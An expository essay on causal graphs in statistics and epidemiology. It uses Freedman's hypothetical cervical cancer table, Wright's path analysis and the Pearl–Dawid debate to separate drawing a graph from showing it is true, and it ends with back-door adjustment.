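# Drawing a causal graph and showing that it is true: assumptions and proof in causal inference

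## What a causal graph says

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Each point represents a variable, anything that can differ from case to case, such as a person's age or whether she has an infection. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use these graphs to work out whether data can answer a causal question, and by what formula. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces the idea to path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921, and its modern form to work by Judea Pearl and by Peter Spirtes and colleagues. Drawing a graph can take minutes, but showing that it is true of the world can take decades, and researchers disagree about how far the drawing can go ahead without that proof.

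### One table and two graphs

The statistician David Freedman, a critic of causal modelling in the social sciences, made up a small table that shows what is at stake. Many studies had found cervical cancer to be more common among women exposed to herpes or chlamydia, two sexually transmitted infections. Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, supposed that the yearly numbers of cases per 100,000 women were these:

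| | Chlamydia | No chlamydia | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herpes | 200 | 116 | 130 |
| No herpes | 180 | 80 | 87 |
| All women | 190 | 90 | 100 |

The figures are hypothetical, though Freedman thought them not unreasonable. He asked the reader to treat them as exact rates for the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

Suppose biotechnology eliminates both infections. If they cause the cancer, every woman will face the rate of those who have neither, and the overall rate will fall from 100 to 80. If they are only signs that a woman is more likely to have caught human papillomavirus (HPV), and HPV causes the cancer, the rate will stay at 100. The nine numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

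The two infections tend to occur together. The rate of 130 among all women with herpes is one sixth of the way from 116 to 200, so one in six of these women must also have chlamydia. By the same arithmetic, 7 in 100 women without herpes have chlamydia. People catch both infections through sex, so the graphs below give them a common cause, labelled "sexual contact".

```
Graph A: the infections cause the cancer

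                 ┌──→ herpes ─────┐
sexual contact ──┤                ├──→ cancer
                 └──→ chlamydia ──┘

Graph B: the infections are only markers

                 ┌──→ herpes
sexual contact ──┼──→ chlamydia
                 └──→ HPV ──→ cancer
```

Epidemiologists already leaned towards graph B when Freedman wrote, and it has since become largely accepted in medicine. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Cervical cancer* (2026) attributes almost all cases to infection with cancer-causing types of HPV. But it also lists other sexually transmitted infections among the factors that make progression to cancer more likely, so the absence of arrows from herpes and chlamydia to cancer is less certain than the arrow from HPV.

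Alqassim, Al-Qahtani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on that point in *Sexually transmitted co-infections as biological modifiers of HPV-driven cervical carcinogenesis*. Their results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of disease in infected and uninfected women and equal 1 when there is no association. For chlamydia, the ratio is 2.21 in prospective studies and drops to 1.76 after adjustment for HPV, with a confidence interval (1.03 to 3.01) that barely excludes 1. A large Costa Rican study of HPV-positive women found no association with precancer, while a Danish one found a ratio of 2.8 for advanced stages of precancer. The reviewers draw no firm conclusion about the role of chlamydia.

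They judge the evidence on genital herpes too weak to count it as an independent contributor. *Association Between Herpes Simplex Virus Type 2 and High-Risk Human Papillomavirus Infections*, an analysis of American survey data from 2009 to 2016, did find a ratio of 2.42 after adjusting for HPV. But most HPV infections clear within two years and the cancer usually takes fifteen or more to develop, so a woman's HPV status when surveyed may be a poor measure of the exposure that mattered. An epidemiologist today would probably draw graph B, perhaps with a doubtful arrow from chlamydia to cancer.

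### Arrows, missing arrows and paths

Both diagrams are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which means that every link has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. In the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) define an arrow from one variable to another to mean that the first has a direct effect on the second for at least one individual. A missing arrow means that the first has no direct effect on the second for any individual in the population. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Graph A has an arrow from herpes to cancer, but a biologist who accepted that arrow might add inflammation between the two, replacing the single arrow with a chain.

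A path is any route from one variable to another along the links, whichever way the arrows point, that visits no variable twice. Three kinds of variable matter on a path:

- A **mediator** passes an effect along. In graph B, HPV is a mediator between sexual contact and cancer.
- A **confounder** is a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In graph B, sexual contact is a confounder of herpes and cancer: it leads to herpes, and through HPV it leads to cancer.
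- A **collider** is a variable into which two arrows of the path point. In graph A, cancer is a collider on the path herpes → cancer ← chlamydia.

An arrow in a causal graph does not show whether an effect is harmful or protective, how large it is, or how two causes combine. In Freedman's table, chlamydia is associated with 100 extra cases among women without herpes and 84 among those with herpes. Graph A would look the same if those figures were 5 and 500.

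Omitting an arrow is a much stronger assumption than drawing one. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, explain why using linear equations, in which a number called a coefficient measures each effect. Drawing an arrow rules out only a coefficient of zero, while omitting it rules out every other value. They illustrate this with a model of four variables, each of which affects the other three, with unmeasured influences that may be correlated across all four. This model has twelve arrows and represents, in their words, "near total ignorance about the data-generating process". None of its coefficients can be estimated from data. If we remove nine arrows to leave a simple chain and assume that the unmeasured influences are uncorrelated, we can estimate all three remaining effects from the data.

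Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls the substantive assumptions of a diagram "negative causal assertions". In his main example, about soil fumigants, eelworms and oat yields, the diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield. The missing arrow is the assumption that those worms can harm the crop only through the worms present later.

Leaving out a variable can also be a strong claim. Hernán and Robins require a causal graph to include every common cause of any two variables in it, measured or not. Graph A omits HPV and has no arrow from sexual contact to cancer, so whoever draws it asserts that sex affects cervical cancer only through herpes and chlamydia. The predicted fall to 80 depends on that assertion.

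### Observing and intervening

Freedman's point about the table depends on the difference between two procedures. In the first, an investigator takes the population as it is, selects the women who have neither infection, and computes their cancer rate. In the second, someone changes the population by intervening so that no woman has either infection, and then computes the rate for all the women.

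The usual notation marks the difference with the word "do". P(cancer | herpes = no, chlamydia = no) is the probability of cancer among women observed to have neither infection, and the table gives it as 80 in 100,000. P(cancer | do(herpes = no, chlamydia = no)) is the probability of cancer after an intervention that keeps all women free of both infections. Under graph A this is also 80 in 100,000, and under graph B it is 100 in 100,000.

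An intervention in this sense acts only on the named variables. A vaccine against herpes and a cure for chlamydia would come close to this. A campaign that reduced both infections by persuading people to have fewer partners would not, because it would act on sexual contact, which under graph B would lower the cancer rate too.

Structural equations make the idea precise. Each variable gets an equation with its direct causes on the right-hand side, together with a disturbance term, ε, for everything else that influences it. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A whether the person enrols, and Y later employment:

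L = f_L(ε_L)
A = f_A(L, ε_A)
Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

The functions can have any shape. The equals sign means "is determined by", so the equations cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra. To represent do(A = a), the analyst replaces the second equation with A = a and leaves the other two unchanged. Enrolment then no longer depends on motivation, but employment still depends on both.

The same operation explains the two answers in the cancer example. In graph A, the equation for cancer is K = f_K(H, C, ε_K), where K is cancer, H is herpes and C is chlamydia. Setting H and C to "no" changes the equation's inputs and therefore the cancer rate. In graph B, the equation is K = f_K(V, ε_K), where V is HPV. Setting H and C to "no" doesn't change this equation or its inputs, so the cancer rate stays the same.

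The equations come with two assumptions. The first, in Pearl's version, is that the disturbances are independent of one another, so any outside factor that influences two variables must be included in the graph as its own variable. The second, called autonomy or modularity, is that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that this does not always hold in real systems, since a treatment may change a patient's behaviour or how an outcome is recorded. For instance, a programme that cured chlamydia might also bring more women to cervical screening, and then the old equation for cancer would no longer hold.

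### What a graph implies about data

Structural equations concern mechanisms, which nobody observes directly. The link to data is a rule about the joint distribution, the table of probabilities for every combination of values. If the graph is right and the disturbances are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For job training:

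P(L, A, Y) = P(L) · P(A | L) · P(Y | L, A)

This product holds for any three variables because its graph has no missing arrows. If a lottery decides who enrols instead, the arrow from L to A disappears and the middle factor becomes P(A). The formula then implies that motivation and enrolment are independent, which could be false.

The factorisation also gives a compact way to write an intervention. Under do(A = a), the factor for A drops out, which leaves P(L) · P(Y | L, A = a). Among people who chose to enrol, the corresponding product is P(L | A = a) · P(Y | L, A = a). The two differ only in the first factor, which is the distribution of motivation in the whole population under the intervention, but only among those who enrolled in the observed data.

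An equivalent way to state the factorisation is the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of every variable that it does not affect. Hernán and Robins illustrate it with aspirin, which in their example lowers the risk of heart disease only by reducing the clumping of platelets in the blood:

aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease

Aspirin users have less heart disease than other people. But among people with the same degree of clumping, knowing who took aspirin does not help predict who develops heart disease, because clumping is its only direct cause in the graph.

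The Markov condition covers a variable and its direct causes. For other questions about whether two variables should be independent given others, researchers use a graphical test called d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). They check whether each path between the two variables is open, meaning that association can flow along it, or blocked. Holding a variable "fixed" here means looking only at cases that share its value, without intervening on anything. The whole rule can be explained with three small graphs.

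In a chain, such as the aspirin example, association flows from end to end, and holding the middle variable fixed blocks it.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause:

carrying a lighter ← smoking → lung cancer

Lighters do not cause lung cancer, but people who carry them get it more often because they are more likely to smoke. Among non-smokers, the association vanishes. In the graph, holding smoking, the middle variable, fixed blocks the path between lighters and lung cancer.

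A collider works the other way round. Suppose that a certain genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and that the variant has no effect on whether people smoke:

genetic variant → heart disease ← smoking

In the general population the variant and smoking are independent, since a shared effect creates no association between its causes. But if a study includes only heart patients, the two are associated. A patient without the variant is more likely to be a smoker than one with it, because something must have caused the disease. An investigator who overlooked the selection might conclude that the variant protects against smoking. Holding fixed a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. Hernán and Robins give the example of a diuretic that doctors prescribe after diagnosing heart disease. Restricting a study to people who take the drug would also open the path.

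A path is blocked if the analyst holds fixed a non-collider on it, or if it contains a collider and the analyst holds fixed neither that collider nor any of its effects. A set of variables d-separates two others if holding that set fixed blocks every path between them. Pearl proved that, under the causal Markov condition, d-separated variables must be independent. The converse, that every independence in the data reflects a d-separation in the graph, also requires assuming faithfulness.

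In the cancer example, the test shows that Graph A implies that sexual contact and cancer are independent among women with the same herpes and chlamydia status, while Graph B implies that herpes and cancer are independent among women with the same amount of sexual contact. Both claims involve a variable that Freedman's table lacks. Neither graph implies any independence among the three variables that the table contains.

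### The same distribution with other arrows

The factorisation does not require the arrows to stand for causal effects. Statisticians and computer scientists often use a directed acyclic graph simply to store a joint distribution compactly, and they then call it a Bayesian network.

The graph aspirin → clumping → heart disease factorises as P(A) · P(B | A) · P(Y | B), with A for aspirin, B for platelet clumping and Y for heart disease. By the rules of probability, P(A) · P(B | A) equals P(B) · P(A | B), so the same distribution also factorises along the graph aspirin ← clumping → heart disease. The two graphs are equally correct as Bayesian networks, but they differ as causal graphs, because in the second one giving people aspirin would have no effect on heart disease.

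The blog post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* works through an example with four variables: rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement. A textbook algorithm builds a network by adding the variables one at a time and drawing arrows into each from the earlier variables it depends on. If the order is rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, the network looks sensible, with arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet and from wet to slippery. If the order is wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain, the network has arrows from wet to rain, from sprinkler to rain, and from wet to sprinkler. Both networks reproduce every probability in the data, including a one-in-four chance of rain. Their predictions differ only for interventions. If someone keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin, the chance of rain stays at one in four according to the first network but falls sharply according to the second.

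A causal graph is therefore a Bayesian network with an additional claim attached. Wang and colleagues' definition requires the observed distribution to factorise along the graph. It also requires the distribution that would follow any intervention to factorise in the same way, with the factors for the manipulated variables removed. Observational data provide direct evidence only about the first requirement. Freedman made this point about computer programs that search data for causal graphs. Whether the arrows a program finds represent causes or mere associations depends on which of these the user assumes the underlying arrows represent. Dawid (2010), in the similarly critical *Beware of the DAG!*, calls for clearly separating formal causal language from the intuitive causal assumptions that people bring to it.

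### Four acts

Work with a causal graph involves four different acts, which published studies often run together.

*Specifying* a graph means stating which arrows are present and which are absent, regardless of how well supported those claims are. Anyone who draws graph A has specified it, even though it leaves out HPV.

To *derive* is to work out what follows if the graph is true. Graph A implies that the cancer rate after eliminating both infections would equal the present rate among women who have neither. This mathematical derivation is valid even though graph A is probably wrong. Most of Pearl's 1995 paper is derivation. It offers methods for deciding whether a set of assumptions is enough to compute an effect, for finding the formula if it is, and for suggesting further observations or experiments if it is not. Its purpose, he writes, is "not to validate or repudiate such domain-specific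 assumptions". Bollen and Pearl similarly describe the usual analysis as a study of what would be the case if the causal assumptions were true.

To *estimate* the derived quantity is to calculate an approximate value for it from a finite sample. With real data, the figure of 80 would come with a margin of error, and much of statistics aims to make such margins small and accurate. Even a precise estimate can be of the wrong quantity. In a handbook chapter on causal inference in epidemiology, Didelez remarks that specialised statistical methods are not enough to make an analysis causal.

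To *establish* a graph is to give evidence that both its arrows and its missing arrows are correct. Freedman's table could not establish either graph, even if it recorded the whole population perfectly. The case for graph B draws on evidence about a virus that has no column in the table. This evidence includes laboratory work on two of the virus's proteins, which Alqassim and colleagues report disable two of the cell's own mechanisms for restraining tumour growth.

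## Whether a graph can be drawn without being shown true

Anyone can put arrows on paper without evidence for them. The disputed question is whether the drawing is worth anything before the evidence arrives. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1920s, and the case for saying yes rests on three premises:

1. A graph has a definite content, however weak or strong the evidence for it.
2. What follows from the graph depends on that content alone.
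3. Knowing what follows is useful even before anyone knows whether the graph is true.

Logicians make a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish have lungs; trout are fish; so trout have lungs" is valid but unsound. A logician can confirm that it is valid without knowing any zoology, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must find a false premise. In Freedman's cancer example, someone who thinks that HPV is the cause should therefore dispute graph A rather than the derivation from it.

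### Working with an assumed graph

The oat example in Pearl's 1995 paper shows how much an investigator can learn from a causal graph without showing that it is true. The investigator wants to know how fumigating against eelworms affects the yield. Farmers decide which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's worm population, which nobody measured. The diagram has seven variables and ten arrows, which leaves eleven pairs of variables unconnected. Pearl takes the diagram as given and derives several consequences from it.

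Given the graph, the investigator can compute the effect of fumigation on yield from records of both and of three worm counts, taken before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The computation becomes impossible if an unmeasured factor influences both the final worm count and the yield, but it still works if the factor influences both the count just after treatment and the yield. An investigator who learns this before doing any fieldwork knows to worry about factors such as late-summer rain, which could ruin the study if it affects both worms and oats.

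Pearl defended this way of working more bluntly in *Where does the model come from?* (2021), a letter to the programme committee of a machine-learning conference. A reviewer had called work of this kind "incremental and unlikely to have much impact", citing objections such as "we do not have the model" and "one can never tell if the model is correct". Pearl replied that most innovative work in computer science, and even in statistics, began by assuming a known model. Researchers then asked what the world would have to be like for their problem to be well defined, which algorithms could exploit the model's special features, whether any algorithm could produce the desired result, and whether the model had testable implications.

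The letter offers no historical examples, but it is a good answer for a paper that proposes a method, as the one under review did. A theorem about every graph of a certain shape can be proved without evidence that any particular graph is true. But an epidemiologist who reports that a drug prevents a certain number of deaths a year is making a claim about the world, and it is then right to ask "where does the model come from?" Pearl published the letter to help readers whose reviewers had questioned an assumed graph, but he did not distinguish readers proposing a method from those reporting a finding.

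### Wright and Niles

The first dispute of this kind concerned guinea pigs. Sewall Wright, the inventor of path diagrams, wanted to know how much heredity and environment contributed to differences in the animals' coat patterns. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs the calculation, which Wright published in 1920. In the diagram, each animal's coat pattern has three causes: heredity (H), the environment littermates share before birth (E), and a remainder (D), mostly irregularities in development.

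```
father's heredity ──→ germ cell ──┐
                                  ├──→ H ──┐
mother's heredity ──→ germ cell ──┘        │
                                   E ──────┼──→ coat pattern
                                   D ──────┘
```

Wright gave each arrow a number, called a path coefficient. To define it, imagine holding every other cause of the effect constant while the cause in question varies as usual. The coefficient is the standard deviation that the effect would then have, divided by its actual standard deviation. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation that this cause accounts for. If the causes are independent, the shares add up to one:

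h² + e² + d² = 1

A further rule connects the diagram to data. The correlation between two variables equals the sum, over all the paths that connect them, of the products of the coefficients along each path. Two littermates are connected through their father, through their mother and through their shared environment. With b for the arrow from parent to germ cell and a for the arrow from germ cell to offspring, the correlation between their coats is

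r = h²a²b² + h²a²b² + e²

Mendel's laws give the values of a and b. When animals mate at random, a² and b² are each one half, so the equation reduces to r = h²/2 + e². A parent and its offspring did not share a litter, so by the same rule their correlation is h²/2. With both correlations known, the three equations have one solution. Wright found that heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in a randomly mating group and irregular development for 57.5%, which leaves 0.3% for the shared environment. These shares imply correlations of about 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates.

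The answer depends on the diagram. As Dong points out, reversing the arrow between D and the coat pattern would leave heredity and shared environment as the only causes, and the first equation would become h² + e² = 1. The correlation between littermates could then not be lower than one half, so a correlation of 0.214 would rule that diagram out. One can work this out without believing the diagram.

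*Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) quotes a passage from Wright's 1921 paper that describes two uses for the method. An investigator who knows the causal relations can combine them with correlations to measure the influence along each path, which requires a true diagram. An investigator who is unsure of the relations can still use the method to find "the logical consequences of any particular hypothesis", whether or not the hypothesis is true.

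Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked the method in 1922. He followed Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the time, who regarded causation as only perfect correlation, a limit that real phenomena never reach. Niles repeated this view in part of his attack, arguing that nobody had proved any "inherent necessity" in the laws of nature, so causation could not differ from correlation.

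Niles's other objection does not depend on Pearson's philosophy. He held that the "basic fallacy" was to suppose that one could "set up a priori a comparatively simple graphic system" that truly represented how several variables act on one another. Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator who tried to include all the important causes, and all of their causes, would end up covering the whole universe and still find "no logical stopping place".

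Wright replied in 1923 that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients provide a general formula for deducing causal relations. He said that combining correlations with known causal relations differs from deducing causal relations from correlations. His only answer to the point about the whole universe was that in practice "we can satisfactorily isolate a portion of the universe". Niles responded that the mathematics "seems sound enough" once one grants the preliminary assumptions, "but I do not grant them".

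With that sentence Niles accepted that the argument was valid but denied that it was sound. He had been less clear about this earlier. Dong reports that he had produced supposed counterexamples in which Wright's method led to mathematically impossible coefficients, but had left the arrowheads off the diagrams. Wright's rules allow a connecting path to run back along the arrows to a common cause and then forward again, but never forward to a common effect and then back. Without arrowheads nobody can tell which paths to count, so Niles was calculating from a diagram with different content.

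The objection about the whole universe was stronger, and Wright had no rigorous answer to it. Dong answers it with later theory. A diagram does not need to include the full history of its variables if those with no causes inside the diagram are statistically independent of one another, because their earlier history then adds nothing to the explanation. Dong believes that investigators can often meet this requirement. Denis and Legerski discuss a closely related one, that the unmeasured influences on different variables be uncorrelated, and consider it highly unlikely that anyone could ever satisfy it. Their examples come from psychology and sociology, where a family's income, schooling and neighbourhood tend to be correlated. The requirement is much easier to defend in Wright's work on inheritance in guinea pigs, because chance largely settles which half of a parent's genes each offspring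 receives.

Pearl and the epidemiologist George Davey Smith later disagreed over whether Wright relied on Mendelian inheritance to support his diagrams. Dong's reconstruction suggests that he did, using his knowledge of how guinea pigs inherit traits to decide which arrows to draw and Mendel's laws to calculate two of the coefficients. Epidemiologists now use genetic variants in a related way, as evidence about arrows. Wright's calculation, which founded the field, is therefore a poor example of a graph drawn without evidence. It does show that a critic who rejects the evidence can still check the derivation, as Niles eventually did.

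### What the arrows mean

Drawing a graph can be separated from showing that it is true only if the graph has a definite meaning, and Dawid doubts that many causal graphs do. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) starts from the observation that a graph is a geometric object, whose points and arrows have no connection to infections or crops until someone supplies an interpretation. Dawid compares the arrows of a Bayesian network to contour lines, which are useful on a map although a walker will never see one on the ground. Treating such an arrow as a causal influence simply because it is in the graph mistakes a feature of the representation for a feature of the world.

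People who want to read a graph causally usually use phrases such as "direct cause" and "common cause", concepts that Dawid finds "woolly and hard to pin down". To check whether a graph is correct, an investigator would first need to understand these concepts independently of the graph, and Dawid knows of almost no work that tries to provide such an understanding. If he is right, investigators must settle what a graph's causal claims mean before they can look for evidence of them.

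His remedy is to add a switch F, which he calls a regime indicator, to the graph. When F is "idle", a variable takes whatever value it naturally would. The other settings of F represent outside interventions that force the variable to a particular value. A causal claim is then a claim about which probabilities stay the same when F changes.

The cancer example shows how this works. Let F control both herpes and chlamydia. Graph A implies that the cancer rate among women with neither infection is the same whether they avoided the infections naturally or an intervention removed them. Graph B implies that the switch makes no difference to the cancer rate among all women. In symbols, with K for cancer, H for herpes, C for chlamydia and ⊥ for "is independent of":

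Graph A: K ⊥ F | (H, C)
Graph B: K ⊥ F

Neither line contains the word "cause". If a health authority eliminated both infections, it could compare the cancer rates before and after to get direct evidence about which line was true.

Pearl thinks that the switches are unnecessary. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) says that an arrow from X to Y already means that Y "listens to" X, that is, the value of Y is a function in which X makes a difference for at least one individual. This reading also covers causes that nobody can manipulate, as in the statement that the moon causes tides. Pearl adds that he may doubt whether he knows enough to settle every arrow, but never doubts whether a graph represents the knowledge he does have, for example that roosters do not cause the sunrise. On this view, someone can be unsure whether an arrow exists and still know exactly what it would mean.

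Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replied that "listening" is an obscure metaphor unless someone explains it in more fundamental terms. But he granted that Pearl's causal reading of a graph is "clear and unambiguous". On that reading, the probability of each variable given its direct causes is the same whether those causes took their values naturally or were set by an intervention. Dawid and Pearl therefore agree that a causal graph can have a definite meaning before anyone has tested it. Dawid's criticism still applies to graphs presented without an explanation of how to read the arrows.

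Pearl had also complained that, under Dawid's approach, assumptions must be checked by judgement for every decision variable. Dawid answered, "But of course they must!" He hoped that Pearl would want to check the same assumptions, which Pearl's own graphs leave implicit. Giving the arrows a precise meaning makes clear which assumptions the investigator needs to check, but it doesn't show that they hold.

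Deriving consequences from a causal graph requires assumptions that the drawing does not show. Wright's figure of 42.2% depended on linear and additive effects as well as the arrows. Pearl's equations drop that restriction but still represent an intervention by replacing an equation with a constant. Dawid questions whether that replacement is appropriate in general and wants it justified in each application. So consequences follow from a graph's content alone only if "content" includes the rules for reading the graph. Two people who agree on every arrow can still derive different consequences if one of them doubts that an intervention would leave the other equations unchanged.

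Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, has raised a different objection, that the statement "this graph is causal if its model is correct" is empty. The statement is true of every graph, even one that an analyst drew by tossing coins, so it conveys nothing about any particular graph.

The charge of emptiness is fair against the label "causal", but not against the consequences of a particular graph. "If graph A is right, eliminating both infections will bring the cancer rate down to 80" is true, but the same sentence about graph B is false. Such statements distinguish one graph from another, so they are not empty. The danger Greenland points to arises when readers take the word "causal" to mean that a graph has been verified and mistake the diagram for a finding, as sometimes happens with published graphs.

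### Knowing causes in order to learn causes

Critics can object that a causal graph, even one with a clear meaning, is useless until someone has shown that it is true, and that the method is therefore circular. An investigator who wants to learn what fumigation does to oats first needs a graph, and the graph consists of claims about what causes what. She cannot draw it unless she already knows the causes, in which case she has little to learn.

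But the investigator supplies qualitative claims about which variables directly affect which others, and the method produces a quantity. Wright assumed that heredity and development both influence the coat, and used the method to calculate the figures of 42.2% and 57.5%. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), strongly agrees with Pearl that qualitative and quantitative modelling are separate jobs, though he doubts that the "do" operator makes sense as a general construct.

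The investigator does not need to assume that the treatment works. Pearl's oat diagram contains an arrow from fumigation to yield, but the formula remains correct if that effect is zero. The formula does depend on assumptions about other relationships. One is that the fumigants do not affect the later growth of the worms that survive them. Pearl justifies this by noting that the chemicals are active for only a short time, which someone could establish in a laboratory without growing oats.

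This answers the charge of circularity but leaves a regress, because the claim about the chemicals is itself causal and needs its own justification. Wright thought that there were usually "a priori or experimental grounds" for believing that certain factors directly cause others. Experiments can end the regress, because an investigator who assigns a treatment by lottery knows what determined who got it. The order of events can also settle the direction of some arrows, since a guinea pig's coat cannot alter the genes its parents were born with. In a later paper that Denis and Legerski quote, Wright remarked that biologists deal largely with variables "related in irreversible sequence".

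Some fields have less of this knowledge. In 1928 the psychologist Barbara Burks used path coefficients to study how parental intelligence and home environment influence children's IQ, comparing foster families with biological ones. Denis and Legerski praise the study as a model of careful use and quote a footnote in which Burks described the method as limited by "the rarity with which we have actual knowledge of causal relations". She added that the method cannot itself uncover which variable is the cause and which is the effect.

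The sociologist Hubert Blalock, who helped bring causal models into the social sciences, went further in 1964. He wrote that causal claims rest on the supposition that the investigator has controlled every relevant variable or can safely ignore it, and that such a supposition "can never be tested empirically". Herbert Simon, whose work Blalock built on, had been more careful in 1957. Simon called assumptions about omitted influences "a priori" only in the sense that they do not come from the statistical data being analysed, and considered them "clearly empirical". Simon's version seems better, because although Freedman's table cannot be used to test the missing arrow from herpes to cancer, a study that also recorded HPV could provide evidence about it.

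The regress limits how useful a graph can be before it is shown to be true, but does not make it useless. Suppose a health minister is considering a programme to eliminate herpes and chlamydia to prevent cervical cancer. Knowing only that the rate will fall to 80 if graph A is true gives her no reason to spend the money. If she also learns that the rate will stay at 100 if graph B is true, she knows that her decision depends on which graph is true and that a study of HPV might settle it, even if she has no idea which graph is right.

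Denis and Legerski accept that the mathematics of path analysis is separate from causation. They argue that researchers should treat the method as an enhanced form of regression and drop the causal vocabulary unless they have grounds for it from outside the statistics. Wright set the same condition in 1923. Their advice is sensible for a psychologist reporting a result with little evidence about the arrows. But how much difference heredity makes to a guinea pig's coat is a causal question, and a regression without a causal reading would not answer it.

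### The evidence that goes into a drawing

Separating a graph from its support is harder in practice than in logic, because investigators use evidence while they draw. With seven variables, as in the oat example, more than a billion different directed acyclic graphs are possible, and nobody derives the consequences of them all. Pearl chose one, and his description of the example gives reasons for the choice: farmers decide according to last year's worms, birds and other predators influence how the worms multiply, and the fumigant soon stops working. Consequences could be derived just as validly from a graph that contradicted all of this, but nobody would have a reason to derive them.

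Evidence also affects which variables an analyst can draw. Blalock observed that an analyst has to start from a finite list and that deciding what belongs on it takes "a good deal of thought and research". The methodologist Kenneth Bollen warned in 1989 that adding or removing a variable can change the estimated effects of the others. In the cancer example, an epidemiologist who had never heard of HPV could not have drawn graph B. She could have added a point labelled "some unknown infection", but she would have had no specific virus to test for. Virologists had to find the virus before anyone could specify the graph that most researchers now accept.

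Pearl does not deny any of this. He writes that data alone cannot supply the causal information in a graph, so at least part of it has to come from the judgement of someone who knows the subject. This is a problem for his remark that he never doubts whether a graph represents his knowledge, because a graph can represent an expert's beliefs perfectly and still be false. If a doctor in 1970 believed that herpes caused cervical cancer, graph A might have recorded that belief accurately, but its accuracy as a record would not have been evidence about what caused the cancer.

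The rooster example makes the step from belief to truth look easier than it usually is, because the evidence that roosters do not cause the sunrise is overwhelming. The evidence that chlamydia does not contribute to cervical cancer is far weaker, yet a graph represents both claims in the same way, by leaving out an arrow. An investigator can preserve the difference by writing the grounds for omitting each arrow next to the graph. For the arrow that Pearl omits between fumigation and the later growth of surviving worms, the investigator would record how long the chemical stays active and who measured it. For some other omitted arrows, the investigator would have to write that nobody has looked for an effect.

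## What an identification result proves

Pearl's analysis of the oat field produced a formula for the effect of fumigation that contains only quantities the investigator can record. Researchers call this an identification result. The mathematics behind such results is exact, and since 2006 researchers have had an algorithm that finds the formula for any graph that allows one. But every identification result rests on assumptions, and its value in a particular study depends on whether they hold there.

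### The definition

Tian (2012), in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects*, gives the standard definition. An effect is identifiable from a graph G if any two models that share the graph and agree on the distribution of the observed variables also agree on the effect. In symbols, with v for the observed variables and subscripts for the two models:

if P₁(v) = P₂(v) > 0, then P₁(y | do(x)) = P₂(y | do(x)), for all models 1 and 2 with graph G

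A model here is a full set of structural equations, together with the probabilities of the disturbances and any hidden variables. The investigator knows none of these details, so the definition lets them vary in every way consistent with the graph and the data. The condition "> 0" means every combination of observed values sometimes occurs. For example, if no woman ever had chlamydia without herpes, no data could reveal the cancer rate for that combination.

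Tian takes an arrow to mean a possible direct effect, so a model in which that effect is zero still fits the graph. This definition is looser than Hernán and Robins's.

An identification theorem has this form:

If G is true, then P(y | do(x)) = a stated formula in observed quantities.

Its proof uses no data and establishes only the sentence as a whole, so the theorem stands even if G is false.

Estimating the formula's value from a sample is a separate step. In an interview published in 2022, *Causal Inference: History, Perspectives, Adventures, and Unification*, Pearl said that this step "is no longer causal" and that standard statistical methods can handle it. It can still be hard. By Freedman's figures, a sample of 100,000 women would include about 5,000 with both infections, of whom about ten would develop cervical cancer in a year. Chance could easily make that seven or thirteen, so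 the estimated rate could range from 140 to 260 per 100,000. A larger sample would solve this problem.

Identifying an effect from a graph is not evidence that the graph is true, since effects are easier to identify in graphs that make stronger assumptions. Tian notes that if a graph has no hidden variables, the data determine every effect in it. Pearl pointed out in 1995 that, unless the equations are restricted to a particular form, adding an arrow to a graph can destroy identifiability but never create it. An investigator who cannot identify an effect can therefore delete hidden causes from the graph until it yields a formula for the effect, and the proof of that formula will be valid even if the deleted causes exist.

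### Adjusting for herpes

The best-known identification result deals with confounding. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. If it is open, it carries association between X and Y that X did not produce. A set of variables Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion if it contains no effect of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The effect is then identifiable, and the formula is

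P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

To apply it, the analyst groups the population by the value of Z, finds the rate of Y among those with X = x in each group, and averages these rates, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

If graph A is true, Freedman's table is enough to do this calculation for chlamydia and cancer. The graph has one back-door path, chlamydia ← sexual contact → herpes → cancer. Herpes blocks this path and is not an effect of chlamydia, so adjusting for herpes is enough. Adjusting for herpes would also be enough if herpes were the only common cause of chlamydia and cancer.

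The formula needs the share of women who have herpes, which the table does not list. But the overall rate of 100 is a weighted average of 130, for women with herpes, and 87, for women without. If h is the share with herpes, 130h + 87(1 − h) = 100, so h = 13/43, or about 30%. The cancer rates per 100,000 under intervention are then

all women have chlamydia: 200 × 13/43 + 180 × 30/43 ≈ 186
no woman has chlamydia: 116 × 13/43 + 80 × 30/43 ≈ 91

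The adjusted difference is about 95 per 100,000. The unadjusted difference, 190 − 90 = 100, slightly overstates the effect of chlamydia, because about half of the women who have it also have herpes, compared with 28% of other women. The formula gives both groups the population's herpes rate of 30%.

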